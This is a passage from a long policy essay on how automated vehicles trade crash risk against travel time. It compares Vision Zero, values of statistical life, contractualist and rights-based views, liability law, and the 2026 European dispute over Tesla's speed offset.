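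Even Vision Zero trades some safety for travel time. On the German injury curve, 1.5 per cent of adults hit at 30 km/h die, compared with 0.6 per cent at 20 km/h, so setting the limit at 30 means accepting some deaths to keep traffic moving.

Sweden also prices lives and time when it plans roads. According to Riksdagen's *Samhällsekonomiska analyser för planering av väg- och järnvägsinvesteringar* (2026), a report for the Swedish parliament, time savings make up 60 to 80 per cent of the measured benefits of transport investments. Persson (2025) gives the 2024 values as 46.4 million kronor for preventing a death and 139 kronor for an hour of travel, so one expected death equals about 334,000 hours. The earlier figure of 426,000 hours came from less suitable values. The May 2026 update to the appraisal rules, which Broberg (2026) describes in *ASEK 8.1*, lists no changes to the crash values.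 Swedish planners therefore give time more weight relative to safety than American officials do, even though their parliament has declared road deaths unacceptable.

Defenders of Vision Zero see these trade-offs as temporary compromises on the way to the goal. Governments also limit police budgets, but none aims for an economically optimal number of manslaughters. Sweden's interim target is at most 133 road deaths in 2030, half the average for 2017 to 2019. The official statistics, Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), record 203 deaths in 2025.

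A developer can't use this defence to set a car's speed today, but it does affect how speeds should change as cars become safer. A developer who prices risk would let a safer car drive faster, as the earlier calculation showed. Under Vision Zero, the car could speed up only if crashes at the higher speed would still not kill or seriously injure anyone.

Critics also deny that every road death is unacceptable. Beate Elvebakk, a Norwegian researcher, compared driving to skiing and swimming, where people accept some deaths because participants choose the risk. She contrasted them with workplaces, where professionals are in charge and people do not tolerate deaths. Trafikverket's *This is Vision Zero* rejects this contrast and holds roads to the same standard as railways, shipping and air travel.

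Elvebakk's own distinction favours the stricter standard for robotaxis, because a company does the driving and passengers have no more control than people on a plane. According to *Vision zero: How it all started*, one of the policy's founding ideas was that no "professional provider" may trade citizens' life and health for benefits to society.

### Many minutes against one life

Another objection is that small gains to many people should not add up to outweigh one person's death. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended this kind of view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). His theory, *contractualism*, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only because of its effects on individuals, so people with minor complaints cannot combine them.

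In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician called Jones is trapped in a television transmitter and is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks rescuers should free Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 40,000 regular passengers who each take 500 trips a year. A faster setting would save a minute on every trip and cause one additional death a year among these passengers. Together they would save 20 million minutes, or 333,000 hours, a year, which is almost exactly equivalent to one death under the Swedish values.

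The faster setting is a reasonable gamble when judged by each passenger's prospects beforehand. Each passenger gains 8.3 hours a year, worth 1,158 kronor, in exchange for a one-in-40,000 risk of death, equivalent to losing 1,160 kronor. If the setting saved slightly more time, a typical passenger would be better off accepting it. Afterward, however, one person has died and nobody else has gained more than 8.3 hours that year, so the victim has a far stronger complaint against the faster setting than any other passenger could have against the slower one.

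In his 1998 book, Scanlon thought that a low probability of harm affected how much care others had to take but did not weaken the complaint of the person who ends up harmed. Critics such as Barbara Fried replied that judging by outcomes would rule out almost any useful activity, including driving at 30 km/h and building a hospital, because anything that enough people do will eventually kill someone. Johann Frick argued in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that contractualists should instead judge prospects beforehand. Each passenger in the example could then accept the faster setting by weighing their own time against their own risk, without anyone adding up minutes across people.

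In a 1997 paper, Alastair Norcross noted that a lower speed limit on American highways would save many lives, yet few people think it wrong not to impose one. He concluded that we already let many small conveniences outweigh some deaths. But most highway drivers benefit from the higher limit themselves, so one can accept it without accepting his conclusion.

It may still seem wrong to go ahead when a death is predictable. Over ten years, ten additional deaths would be expected in the example fleet, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. The company would be practically certain that somebody will die, but would not know who. If it found that nearly all of the added risk fell on one woman who boards at a blind junction every day, she would face likely death to save 8.3 hours a year, and she could reasonably refuse. A company that justifies its speed by what each passenger can expect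 therefore has to check how evenly it spreads the risk.

Other philosophers, including Alex Voorhoeve, think that enough serious losses, such as lost limbs, can together outweigh a death, but that trivial losses never can, however many there are. A commuter's one-minute delay would then count for nothing against a death, though delaying an ambulance by a minute might count for a lot. It is hard to say which losses are trivial, since a car that ignored all ordinary delays would hardly move.

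### Risk without consent

The argument from people's prospects beforehand no longer works if the additional person who dies is a pedestrian. If the added risk falls on 40,000 residents who never use the robotaxis, each faces an additional one-in-40,000 risk of death a year and saves no time.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the principle that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Applied strictly, this right would let any resident stop all traffic, including ambulances. Hansson therefore allows an exception for risks that are part of a fair social system benefiting the person at risk. For example, two neighbours who both drive endanger each other slightly, but both get to travel, so neither has much reason to object.

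Hansson also distinguishes the people who bear a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. A driver alone on an empty road is all three. When a robotaxi passes parked vans, a child who might step out from between them bears the risk, the passenger saves time, and the company sets the speed and collects the fare.

Some critics of Vision Zero argue that people accept the risks of traffic by using the roads. Hansson answers a similar argument with the example of a bungee jumper, who wants the thrill but would happily use a safer cord if the jump were otherwise the same. A child crossing the street wants to get to school and probably has no other way there, so crossing does not show that the child accepts cars passing at 50 km/h instead of 30.

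The argument from reciprocity is weakest for people who never travel by car. They still benefit from ambulances, buses and deliveries, which gives them a reason to accept some traffic, but little reason to accept more danger so that a passenger can arrive four seconds earlier. Robotaxis could make the exchange fairer by carrying blind people, older people and others who cannot drive, if they can afford the fares. Someone who uses the service twice a year would still benefit much less from its speed than a daily commuter.

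Companies could also compensate the people they put at risk. *Transportsektorns samhällsekonomiska kostnader 2025* (2026), by Sweden's transport analysis agency, Trafikanalys, estimates that driving a car in town imposes crash costs of 0.645 kronor per kilometre on others, 46 times as much as in the countryside. Electricity tax on an electric car driven in town is about 0.112 kronor per kilometre, which covers only 10 per cent of the car's external costs, including crashes, noise, road wear and particles from tyres and brakes.

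If a fleet operator's cars drove 50 million kilometres a year in a town and it paid the full crash cost, it would owe about 32 million kronor a year. It could spend the money on safer crossings along the streets its cars use, which would help the people at risk more directly than a payment to the national treasury. But money cannot compensate someone who has died, and a resident who receives it has still had no chance to refuse the risk. Hansson's approach also requires people at risk to have some influence over that risk, for example through a local decision on how fast cars may pass their homes.

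### Unfair shares

Total harm can fall while harm to some groups rises. Suppose that human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year, 70 of them in cars and 30 among pedestrians and cyclists. If driverless cars reduce deaths in cars to 20 but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rise to 40, the total falls by 40 per cent even though pedestrians and cyclists are in more danger.

Age affects who bears this risk. Trafikanalys found that among people who died on Swedish roads in 2025, the youngest and pensioners were more likely than others to have been walking or cycling. Between 1970 and 2020, annual deaths fell by 92 per cent among Swedish pedestrians and by 77 per cent among car drivers, according to Trafikverket. But people also spend less time walking and cycling in traffic than they used to, so the fall in pedestrian deaths may overstate how much safer walking has become. Part of it may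 come from people giving up walking, perhaps because they were afraid of the cars.

Poorer districts could also bear more than their share of the risk. If they have wider roads and fewer crossings, a car that drives at the speed limit everywhere will endanger their residents more. Trafikverket's *Analysmetod och samhällsekonomiska kalkylvärden för transportsektorn* (2024), the Swedish appraisal manual, calls for a separate analysis of who gains and who loses. It accepts that an unfair distribution can make a project undesirable even if its total benefits are large.

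Analysts can build fairness into the total with *equity weights*, which count gains and losses more heavily for some people than for others. In its appraisal guidance, the UK Treasury describes weights that rise as income falls, with an elasticity of 1.3. A person on half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5, and one on twice the median about 0.4.

These weights can reverse the effect of pricing by income. In the earlier example of a rich passenger among poor pedestrians, one expected death equals only 157,000 hours with income-based values, but about 952,000 hours with equity weights. A single value for everyone gives 628,000 hours and requires no data on anyone's income. A developer who added income weights to a single value would correct for income twice. Giving extra weight to pedestrians and cyclists makes more sense because they gain nothing from the car's speed.

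Even with weights, a large enough time saving can justify any risk to one person. A ceiling on individual risk prevents this. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, suggested that no member of the public should face a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year from an industrial activity. It treated a risk of one in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

Suppose that 1,000 driverless cars a day drive along 100 metres of parked vans at 30 km/h and cause one death per billion passes, or one in about 2,700 years. If a child who often plays there bears a tenth of the risk, her chance of being killed is about one in 27,000 a year. If risk rises with the cube of speed, limiting her annual risk to one in 10,000 would allow speeds of up to 42 km/h, and limiting it to one in a million would slow the cars to 9 km/h.

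If the number of cars doubled, the first ceiling would allow only 33 km/h. The child's risk depends on every car that passes, so a company cannot apply the ceiling without knowing how many cars its competitors send down the street.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law allows people to weigh a risk against the burden of reducing it, but favours safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer had to weigh a risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avoid it. The employer could omit a precaution only if that sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let the employer omit a precaution whose burden even slightly outweighed its benefit.

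The law sets no numerical factor for gross disproportion. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance cites evidence from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which suggested a factor of about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones. A factor of 2 raises the US exchange rate from 628,000 hours per expected death to 1.26 million, and a factor of 10 raises it to 6.28 million.

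This standard errs in favor of the person at risk, which seems right when someone else chooses the risk and gains from it. It still trades some safety for time, so it will not satisfy people who object to any such trade. Economists can also object that a factor of 10 wastes resources if the same effort would save more lives elsewhere. This objection is weaker for a car's speed, because saving a passenger 12 seconds does not make a crossing in another town safer.

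### Fewer harms than human driving

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. The commission wrote that protecting people takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations. It would allow licensing only if automated systems were expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a *positive balance of risks*. This condition sets a minimum standard without putting a price on lives or time.

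The minimum is easy to meet if the comparison is with an average driver. As with the fixed risk ceiling, a car with a fifth of the human risk at the same speed could travel at almost 132 km/h on the example road and be no more dangerous than a human driver at 88 km/h. The driverless cars that made the city's pedestrians and cyclists less safe would also pass a comparison of totals. Another of the commission's rules supports comparing each group separately, because it forbids those who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved.

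The commission expected more of automated cars than a favorable comparison with human drivers. It wanted harm to keep falling until it disappeared, and cars to drive defensively and avoid critical situations wherever practically possible. These rules are a reason for a robotaxi to go more slowly than a positive balance of risks requires, but the commission did not specify by how much.

### The same street under each standard

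These standards differ widely when applied to the row of parked vans. In the table, each car carries one passenger and the speed limit is 50 km/h. For the German comparison, human drivers pass the vans at 40 km/h and have five times the driverless car's risk at any given speed. The rows for gross disproportion use the US exchange rate multiplied by each of the two factors from the inquiry.

| Standard | Speed | Time for 100 metres | Deaths per billion passes |
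|---|---|---|---|
| Positive balance of risks alone | 50 km/h | 7.2 seconds | 4.6 |
| Ceiling of one in 10,000 a year | 42 km/h | 8.6 seconds | 2.7 |
| Official US values | 35 km/h | 10.4 seconds | 1.5 |
| Vision Zero | 30 km/h | 12.0 seconds | 1.0 |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 2 | 29 km/h | 12.4 seconds | 0.9 |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 10 | 19 km/h | 18.5 seconds | 0.3 |
| Ceiling of one in a million a year | 9 km/h | 39.8 seconds | 0.03 |

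The two ceilings and the positive balance of risks set only maximum speeds, and a developer could use a price to choose a lower one. Doubling the usual weight on the child's risk has the same effect as a disproportion factor of 2 and leads to 29 km/h.

Hansson's approach would require the company to show the street's residents that they benefit from the traffic and to give them a say in its speed, but it does not determine what that speed should be. Parents would have to speak for the child, who bears much of the risk and cannot vote. A contractualist who judges people's prospects before the outcome is known would also want to know what the child gains. If she never rides in these cars, her added risk at 50 km/h is a much greater burden than the passenger's extra seconds of travel at 30 km/h.

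Vision Zero and the official US values lead to similar speeds here, but they would differ if children rarely played on the street. If the risk were a tenth as high at every speed, the US values would allow the car to drive at the full 50 km/h, and a gross disproportion factor of 10 would allow 35 km/h. Vision Zero would still require 30 km/h, because a child who stepped out just in front of the car would be no more likely to survive the impact.

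## Who sets the trade-off

A car could pass the row of parked vans at anything from 9 to 50 km/h, depending on the standard its developer adopts. Passengers, manufacturers, courts and regulators all influence the choice of standard. Each can push the speed up or down without putting a price on risk, and some have good reasons to avoid doing so.

### Passengers

The simplest arrangement is to let the person in the car decide. American Tesla drivers already have such a choice in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person watches the road. Its modes are Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. A Tesla owner writing for Electrek found that Sloth drives below the speed limit. Magid writes in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* that Mad Max ignores speed limits and reportedly may reach 85 mph while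 weaving between lanes, and that federal regulators are looking into it.

Both columnists object that these modes replaced a control that let drivers set the car's speed. A driver who picks 10 km/h over the limit knows roughly what the car will do, but Tesla decides how fast the car goes in a mode called Hurry.

Passengers know best how much being late matters to them, which is a reason to let them choose. But Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that free choice can leave everyone worse off. They discuss whether owners may set their cars to put the people inside first when a crash is unavoidable. This choice is a prisoner's dilemma, because each owner is safer with the selfish setting whatever others choose, but all owners are in more danger if everyone chooses it than if nobody does.

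The same argument applies to speed. In the worked example, a passenger who ignores the risk to others travels at 101 km/h instead of 88, gains 0.9 cents per kilometre and puts 2.3 cents of extra risk on other people. Suppose Maria and Tom use the same road and each bears the extra risk the other creates. The table shows their gains and losses in cents per kilometre, compared with both travelling at 88 km/h.

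| | Tom chooses 88 km/h | Tom chooses 101 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Maria chooses 88 km/h | Maria 0, Tom 0 | Maria −2.3, Tom +0.9 |
| Maria chooses 101 km/h | Maria +0.9, Tom −2.3 | Maria −1.4, Tom −1.4 |

Maria is 0.9 cents better off at 101 km/h whatever Tom does, and the same is true for Tom. Both therefore choose 101 and lose 1.4 cents, although both would have preferred a rule that kept them at 88. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one setting on everybody.

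The dilemma depends on Maria and Tom endangering each other. A child beside the parked vans has no setting to choose, so an agreement between passengers would not protect her. A mandatory setting also disadvantages passengers on urgent trips, because someone rushing to a hospital gets the same setting as someone going to a café.

A company could partly address both concerns by letting passengers choose a gentler ride than the default but not a faster one. A slower trip usually poses less risk to other people, though the car may delay traffic behind it.

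### Manufacturers

A robotaxi company sells trips, so it earns more when its cars finish them sooner. A car that takes 5 per cent less time per trip can carry about 5 per cent more customers a day. The company also loses money when its cars hurt someone, and the loss can be far larger than any official value of preventing the harm. Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects to lose 1 per cent of its value if the public blames it for a death. It would then act as if preventing that death were worth $500 million, or 36 times the official US figure.

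The fear is realistic. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. But this pressure applies only to crashes that people notice and blame on the company. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the car hits them despite braking at once, the public may never ask whether it had been going too fast.

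Waymo has become stricter about speed limits. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, then a lead engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, told Reuters that the project's cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 mph when surrounding traffic was faster. Waymo now designs its cars to follow the limit, but it has made them bolder within it. Chris Ludwick, a product director at the company, told *The Wall Street Journal* in late 2025 that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive".

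Assertive driving doesn't necessarily trade safety for time, because a hesitant car can confuse the drivers around it. An outsider would need the software's crash rates from before and after the change to tell whether it made the car less safe. The example does show that a speed limit determines little of the trade-off, since a car can obey the limit and still accelerate harder, follow more closely and accept smaller gaps.

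Tesla has asked European regulators for permission to exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic. *Article 39*, Tesla's online dossier of safety evidence for those regulators, describes FSD as a neural network that learns to imitate high-quality human driving. Tesla considers this approach incompatible with traditional rules-based regulation. A regulator could not simply ask to see the weight such a system gives to a collision. The trade-off depends largely on which recordings Tesla chose for training and how it judged the results.

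Mobileye does nearly the opposite and publishes its safe-distance formula. IEEE 2846, an industry standard from 2022, lists assumptions that a developer should make about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but does not set their values.

### Courts

Courts examine the trade-off after someone has suffered harm. In the United States they can use the Hand rule, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the harm, leaving the precaution out is negligent when

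B < P × L

If L is the official VSL, the Hand formula gives the same break-even point as a government appraisal. For example, a company would be negligent for not creeping past the three recreational vehicles if doing so lowered the chance of a death by more than 1 in 184 million. The formula is therefore a method for weighing risk against time, and it gives a break-even point only once someone chooses L. Juries rarely see the calculation in this form. Judges usually ask them whether the defendant behaved reasonably.

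Because of how damages are set, a company may put a lower price on a death than the VSL. American courts generally compensate relatives for losses such as the victim's income and companionship, which can come to much less than $13.7 million. A company that expected to pay $3 million for each death, and cared about nothing else, would treat a death as equal to 138,000 hours of travel. On the example road, its best speed would be 119 km/h instead of 88. That speed would be higher still if the company expected to escape liability for some deaths.

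Juries can add punitive damages, and manufacturers remember the Ford Pinto case. In 1972 a car ran into the back of a stalled Pinto in California. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and badly burning 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeal court upheld the reduced sum in 1981 and condemned Ford's managers for balancing lives and limbs against profits.

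By then the public knew of a Ford memo from 1973 that compared the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks.

| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 × $200,000 | $36.0m |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 × $67,000 | $12.1m |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 × $700 | $1.5m |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | $137.5m |

The law professor Gary Schwartz argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that people had misunderstood the memo. It concerned leaks when vehicles rolled over, covered American cars and light trucks in general, and took its value for a death from the federal safety regulator. That value was based largely on lost earnings. At a VSL of $13.7 million, preventing 180 deaths would be worth $2.47 billion, about two and a half times the cost of the change in today's money, so the safer design would have been justified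 under the modern method.

Jurors may punish a company more for using the better figure, though. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Viscusi gave almost 500 jury-eligible people short accounts of a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement. They punished the company more severely if it had first compared costs and benefits, and they set larger penalties if it had used a higher value for a life. Viscusi suggests that jurors treat the figure as a starting point and set an award large enough to outweigh it.

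A developer who knows these results has a reason not to write the trade-off down. If engineers adjust the software by trial and error until it drives acceptably, the car still implicitly trades crash risk against travel time, but a lawyer has no document to read to a jury. The legal system may therefore discourage the calculation that Hand's formula seems to require.

The experiments are limited because participants read summaries and did not deliberate with other jurors, and because the company in the story always rejected the improvement. Jurors might think better of a company whose analysis led it to slow its cars down.

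Manufacturers of supervised systems can also argue that the driver was in charge, but this defence does not always succeed. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, an earlier driver assistance system, although the driver had been pressing the accelerator and looking for his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

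### Regulators

Speed limits are the oldest public control over the trade-off, but they set only a maximum, so someone still has to decide when a car should drive below the limit.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver. British law already uses almost the same phrase to define careless driving, which includes driving too fast for the conditions. An inspector could therefore ask whether a careful person would have passed the vans at 30 km/h, even if the car braked perfectly afterwards.

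The Act does not assign a value to crash risk. Careful drivers accept some danger to save time, so using them as the benchmark adopts whatever trade-off people consider careful. The benchmark does not determine what a car with much quicker reactions should do, since such a car could drive faster than a careful person and be equally safe.

UN rules, which most European countries apply, are more detailed. Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. One of its benchmarks is a model of a competent driver who takes 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising a danger. The regulation also sets minimum following distances at low speeds. At 50 km/h the car must stay at least 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front. If both vehicles brake equally hard, a car that reacts in half a second needs a gap of only half a second.

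By the earlier calculation, which uses the official US values, that extra second is worthwhile if it prevents more than one death per 2.3 billion trips. The negotiators who wrote the rule thus set part of the trade-off directly, without stating a monetary value. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that a person supervises, such as Tesla's.

American federal law leaves most of this trade-off unspecified. NHTSA sets standards for vehicles and their equipment, manufacturers certify that their products comply, and the agency can seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. It has no standard for how fast an automated car should pass parked vans. Its investigation into whether the car in the Santa Monica crash exercised appropriate caution could in effect create a benchmark after the fact.

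States control traffic law. California posts speed limits, and its "basic speed law" forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent given visibility, traffic and the road. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Texas treats the owner of an automated system as the driver for the purposes of traffic law. These states therefore set speed limits and a loose standard of prudence, but they don't specify how much crash risk is acceptable for a given saving in travel time either.

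### Tesla's speed offset in Europe

European regulators have spent much of 2026 negotiating with Tesla over how far its cars may exceed the speed limit while using the European version of FSD, now called Tesla Assisted Driving. It is not an automated driving system, and RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, stresses that the driver remains responsible and must always stay in control.

RDW gave Tesla's FSD Supervised a provisional approval on 10 April 2026. European law allows this for technology that does not fit existing rules if the manufacturer shows it is at least as safe as those rules require. Other EU countries may recognise the approval while they wait for a vote on EU-wide approval. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes 18 months of assessment, including more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself. RDW also requires Tesla to submit safety reports monthly instead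 of annually, as is usual.

European drivers do not get Sloth or Mad Max. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport authority, describes two other speed functions. One adapts the car's speed to surrounding traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. The other, Speed Offset, originally let the driver set a maximum speed up to 50 per cent above the detected limit. The car could reach that speed when the system assessed the situation as suitable, but did not hold it constantly as cruise control would.

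The table gives the highest speeds under the original margin and a later margin of 10 per cent. The last column uses the German injury curve for an adult hit at that speed, assuming the vehicle does not brake first.

| Speed limit | Margin | Highest speed | Time for 100 metres | Risk of death if hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | None | 30 km/h | 12.0 seconds | 1.5% |
| 30 km/h | 10% | 33 km/h | 10.9 seconds | 1.9% |
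| 30 km/h | 50% | 45 km/h | 8.0 seconds | 5.5% |
| 50 km/h | None | 50 km/h | 7.2 seconds | 8.3% |
| 50 km/h | 10% | 55 km/h | 6.5 seconds | 12.5% |
| 50 km/h | 50% | 75 km/h | 4.8 seconds | 46% |

Tesla gave regulators two reasons for the margin, according to Traficom. The first is that the system sometimes misreads a speed limit and without the margin would drive very slowly on a fast road. The second is that a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when nobody else does so. Tesla says the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time, InsideEVs reports.

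To support its request, Tesla examined 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which the car had exceeded the detected limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. Tesla also reports that its cars in North America had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile with the system on than when driven manually with active safety features. It acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, so the difference may be partly because drivers use the system more in easy conditions.

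The speed study counters the claim that the car speeds past everyone else. It offers little evidence on whether keeping up with speeding traffic is safe, and the Australian crash data did not support that idea on ordinary streets. The study also misses cases where the car detected too high a limit, because the car could then speed without exceeding the detected limit.

The Swedish Transport Administration objected within weeks. It wrote in a letter of 30 April that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the expected safety benefits. It recommended voting against EU approval unless Tesla removed the function, according to Claims Journal (2026). Estonia was also concerned about speeding but approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. Denmark's road authority likewise said that drivers must keep to the limit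 themselves.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, challenged both the function and the approval procedure. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it complains that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could approve hands-off driving across Europe. In September the group called on governments to reject both speed functions. It objects on legal grounds in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026).

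Five days earlier, on 24 September, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists had published a test of the system, covering about 400 km over three days in July. johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that the car broke the limit on 55 per cent of the 30 km/h sections tested in the Brussels region, and averaged 44 km/h on those sections. In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, it drove too fast in 42 per cent of cases. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids this. It was otherwise generally cautious around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them.

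The group, citing the World Health Organization, says a pedestrian's risk of death is almost six times as high at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h. The German curve gives a ratio of 3.4, which is still a large increase.

The most important finding is that the car displayed the wrong limit to its driver in most of the 30 km/h zones. Often it recognised the 30 sign but still displayed 50 as the limit in force. The group compared this to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system in Belgium, replied that the driver "remains 100% responsible". RDW said it would consider the report in its monitoring, and Tesla did not respond to Reuters, whose story Claims Journal carried.

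The ministry is right about the law, and a driver who sees the 30 sign should slow the car. But a false display makes that harder. Legal responsibility also does not change how fast the car goes when drivers trust it. Traficom points out that speeding is very common in Finland and so would probably be common with this system too.

On 6 October Germany's transport ministry offered a compromise, backing approval with a speed margin of at most 10 per cent and conceding that small excesses can sometimes smooth traffic, according to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. On 3 November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut in the maximum margin from 50 to 10 per cent, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The margin now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and other speed functions are off by default, according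 to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026).

The parked-van example roughly shows what the cut means. With the same risks as before, driving at 45 km/h instead of 30 saves 468,000 hours for each additional death, which falls short of the US standard of 628,000 hours. Driving at 33 km/h saves 915,000 hours per additional death, which meets it. Both speeds would meet the standard implied by Sweden's appraisal values, about 334,000 hours, but Swedish officials still wanted the margin removed entirely, so a government can evidently accept a trade-off in its road budget that it won't let an automated car make by breaking the law.

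A smaller margin does not fix the fault that the Belgian group found. If the car mistakes a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h one, it can drive at 50 km/h with no margin and at 55 km/h with the new maximum margin. Correcting errors in the detected speed limits could matter more for pedestrians than cutting the maximum margin from 50 to 10 per cent.

There is not yet enough road data to show how dangerous the system is. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres using it in the Netherlands without what RDW calls relevant incidents. At the death rate in the worked example, ordinary cars would cause only 0.18 deaths over that distance.

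EU governments could vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU population. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that twelve have recognised the Dutch approval so far, and that the European Commission, in a letter, still calls for technical changes to resolve safety concerns. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months. If it passes, the Commission must adapt the general rules. Traficom expects this to take about two years and to allow every manufacturer to use the same technology.

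### Setting or publishing the price

The Tesla dispute produced a public limit on speeding, 10 per cent, but no figure for how much crash risk is acceptable to save an hour of travel. Several proposals would make that figure public.

Viscusi would first change the law that discourages companies from writing down this trade-off. His *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) proposes that companies use the government's value of a statistical life (VSL) in their safety decisions and receive legal protection for doing so. A developer could then use a VSL of $13.7 million in its calculations without giving plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

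Such protection would need conditions, because a company that has to use an official price can still get the answer it wants by underestimating the probability of a crash. Courts could limit the protection to analyses that the company filed with a regulator before the crash, with risk estimates that others could check. Victims' families could still object that they had lost the chance to have a jury punish a decision they consider callous.

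Public authorities could also set the trade-off themselves. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, whose work led to the British Act, concluded in 2022 that how safe is safe enough is ultimately a political question. Ministers could publish a ratio for driving software, stating how many hours of travel time to weigh against one death, as they already do for roads. All companies would then face the same rule, and none could win customers by accepting more risk than its rivals. People who object to weighing deaths against time could ask for a limit on risk instead, and officials could publish the ratio that the limit implies on different streets.

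Disclosure requires less agreement. An independent tester could infer each car's implied price from how fast it drives on standard test streets, using the method described earlier, and publish the result. The company would not have to reveal its software, which matters because RDW says commercially sensitive information limits what it can explain about the Tesla approval. A tester's report would also look less like the Pinto memo, since the company would not have written it.

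The price found by such a test depends on the tester's risk model, so the report should also include the speeds. A manufacturer might make its cars behave better under test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions until regulators exposed it in 2015. Records from real trips would make that harder. A city could require each fleet to report how fast its cars pass schools and parked vehicles, street by street, and to give notice before a software update raises those speeds. Residents could then see whether cars drive faster past their homes than in the next district, and object before anyone is hurt.
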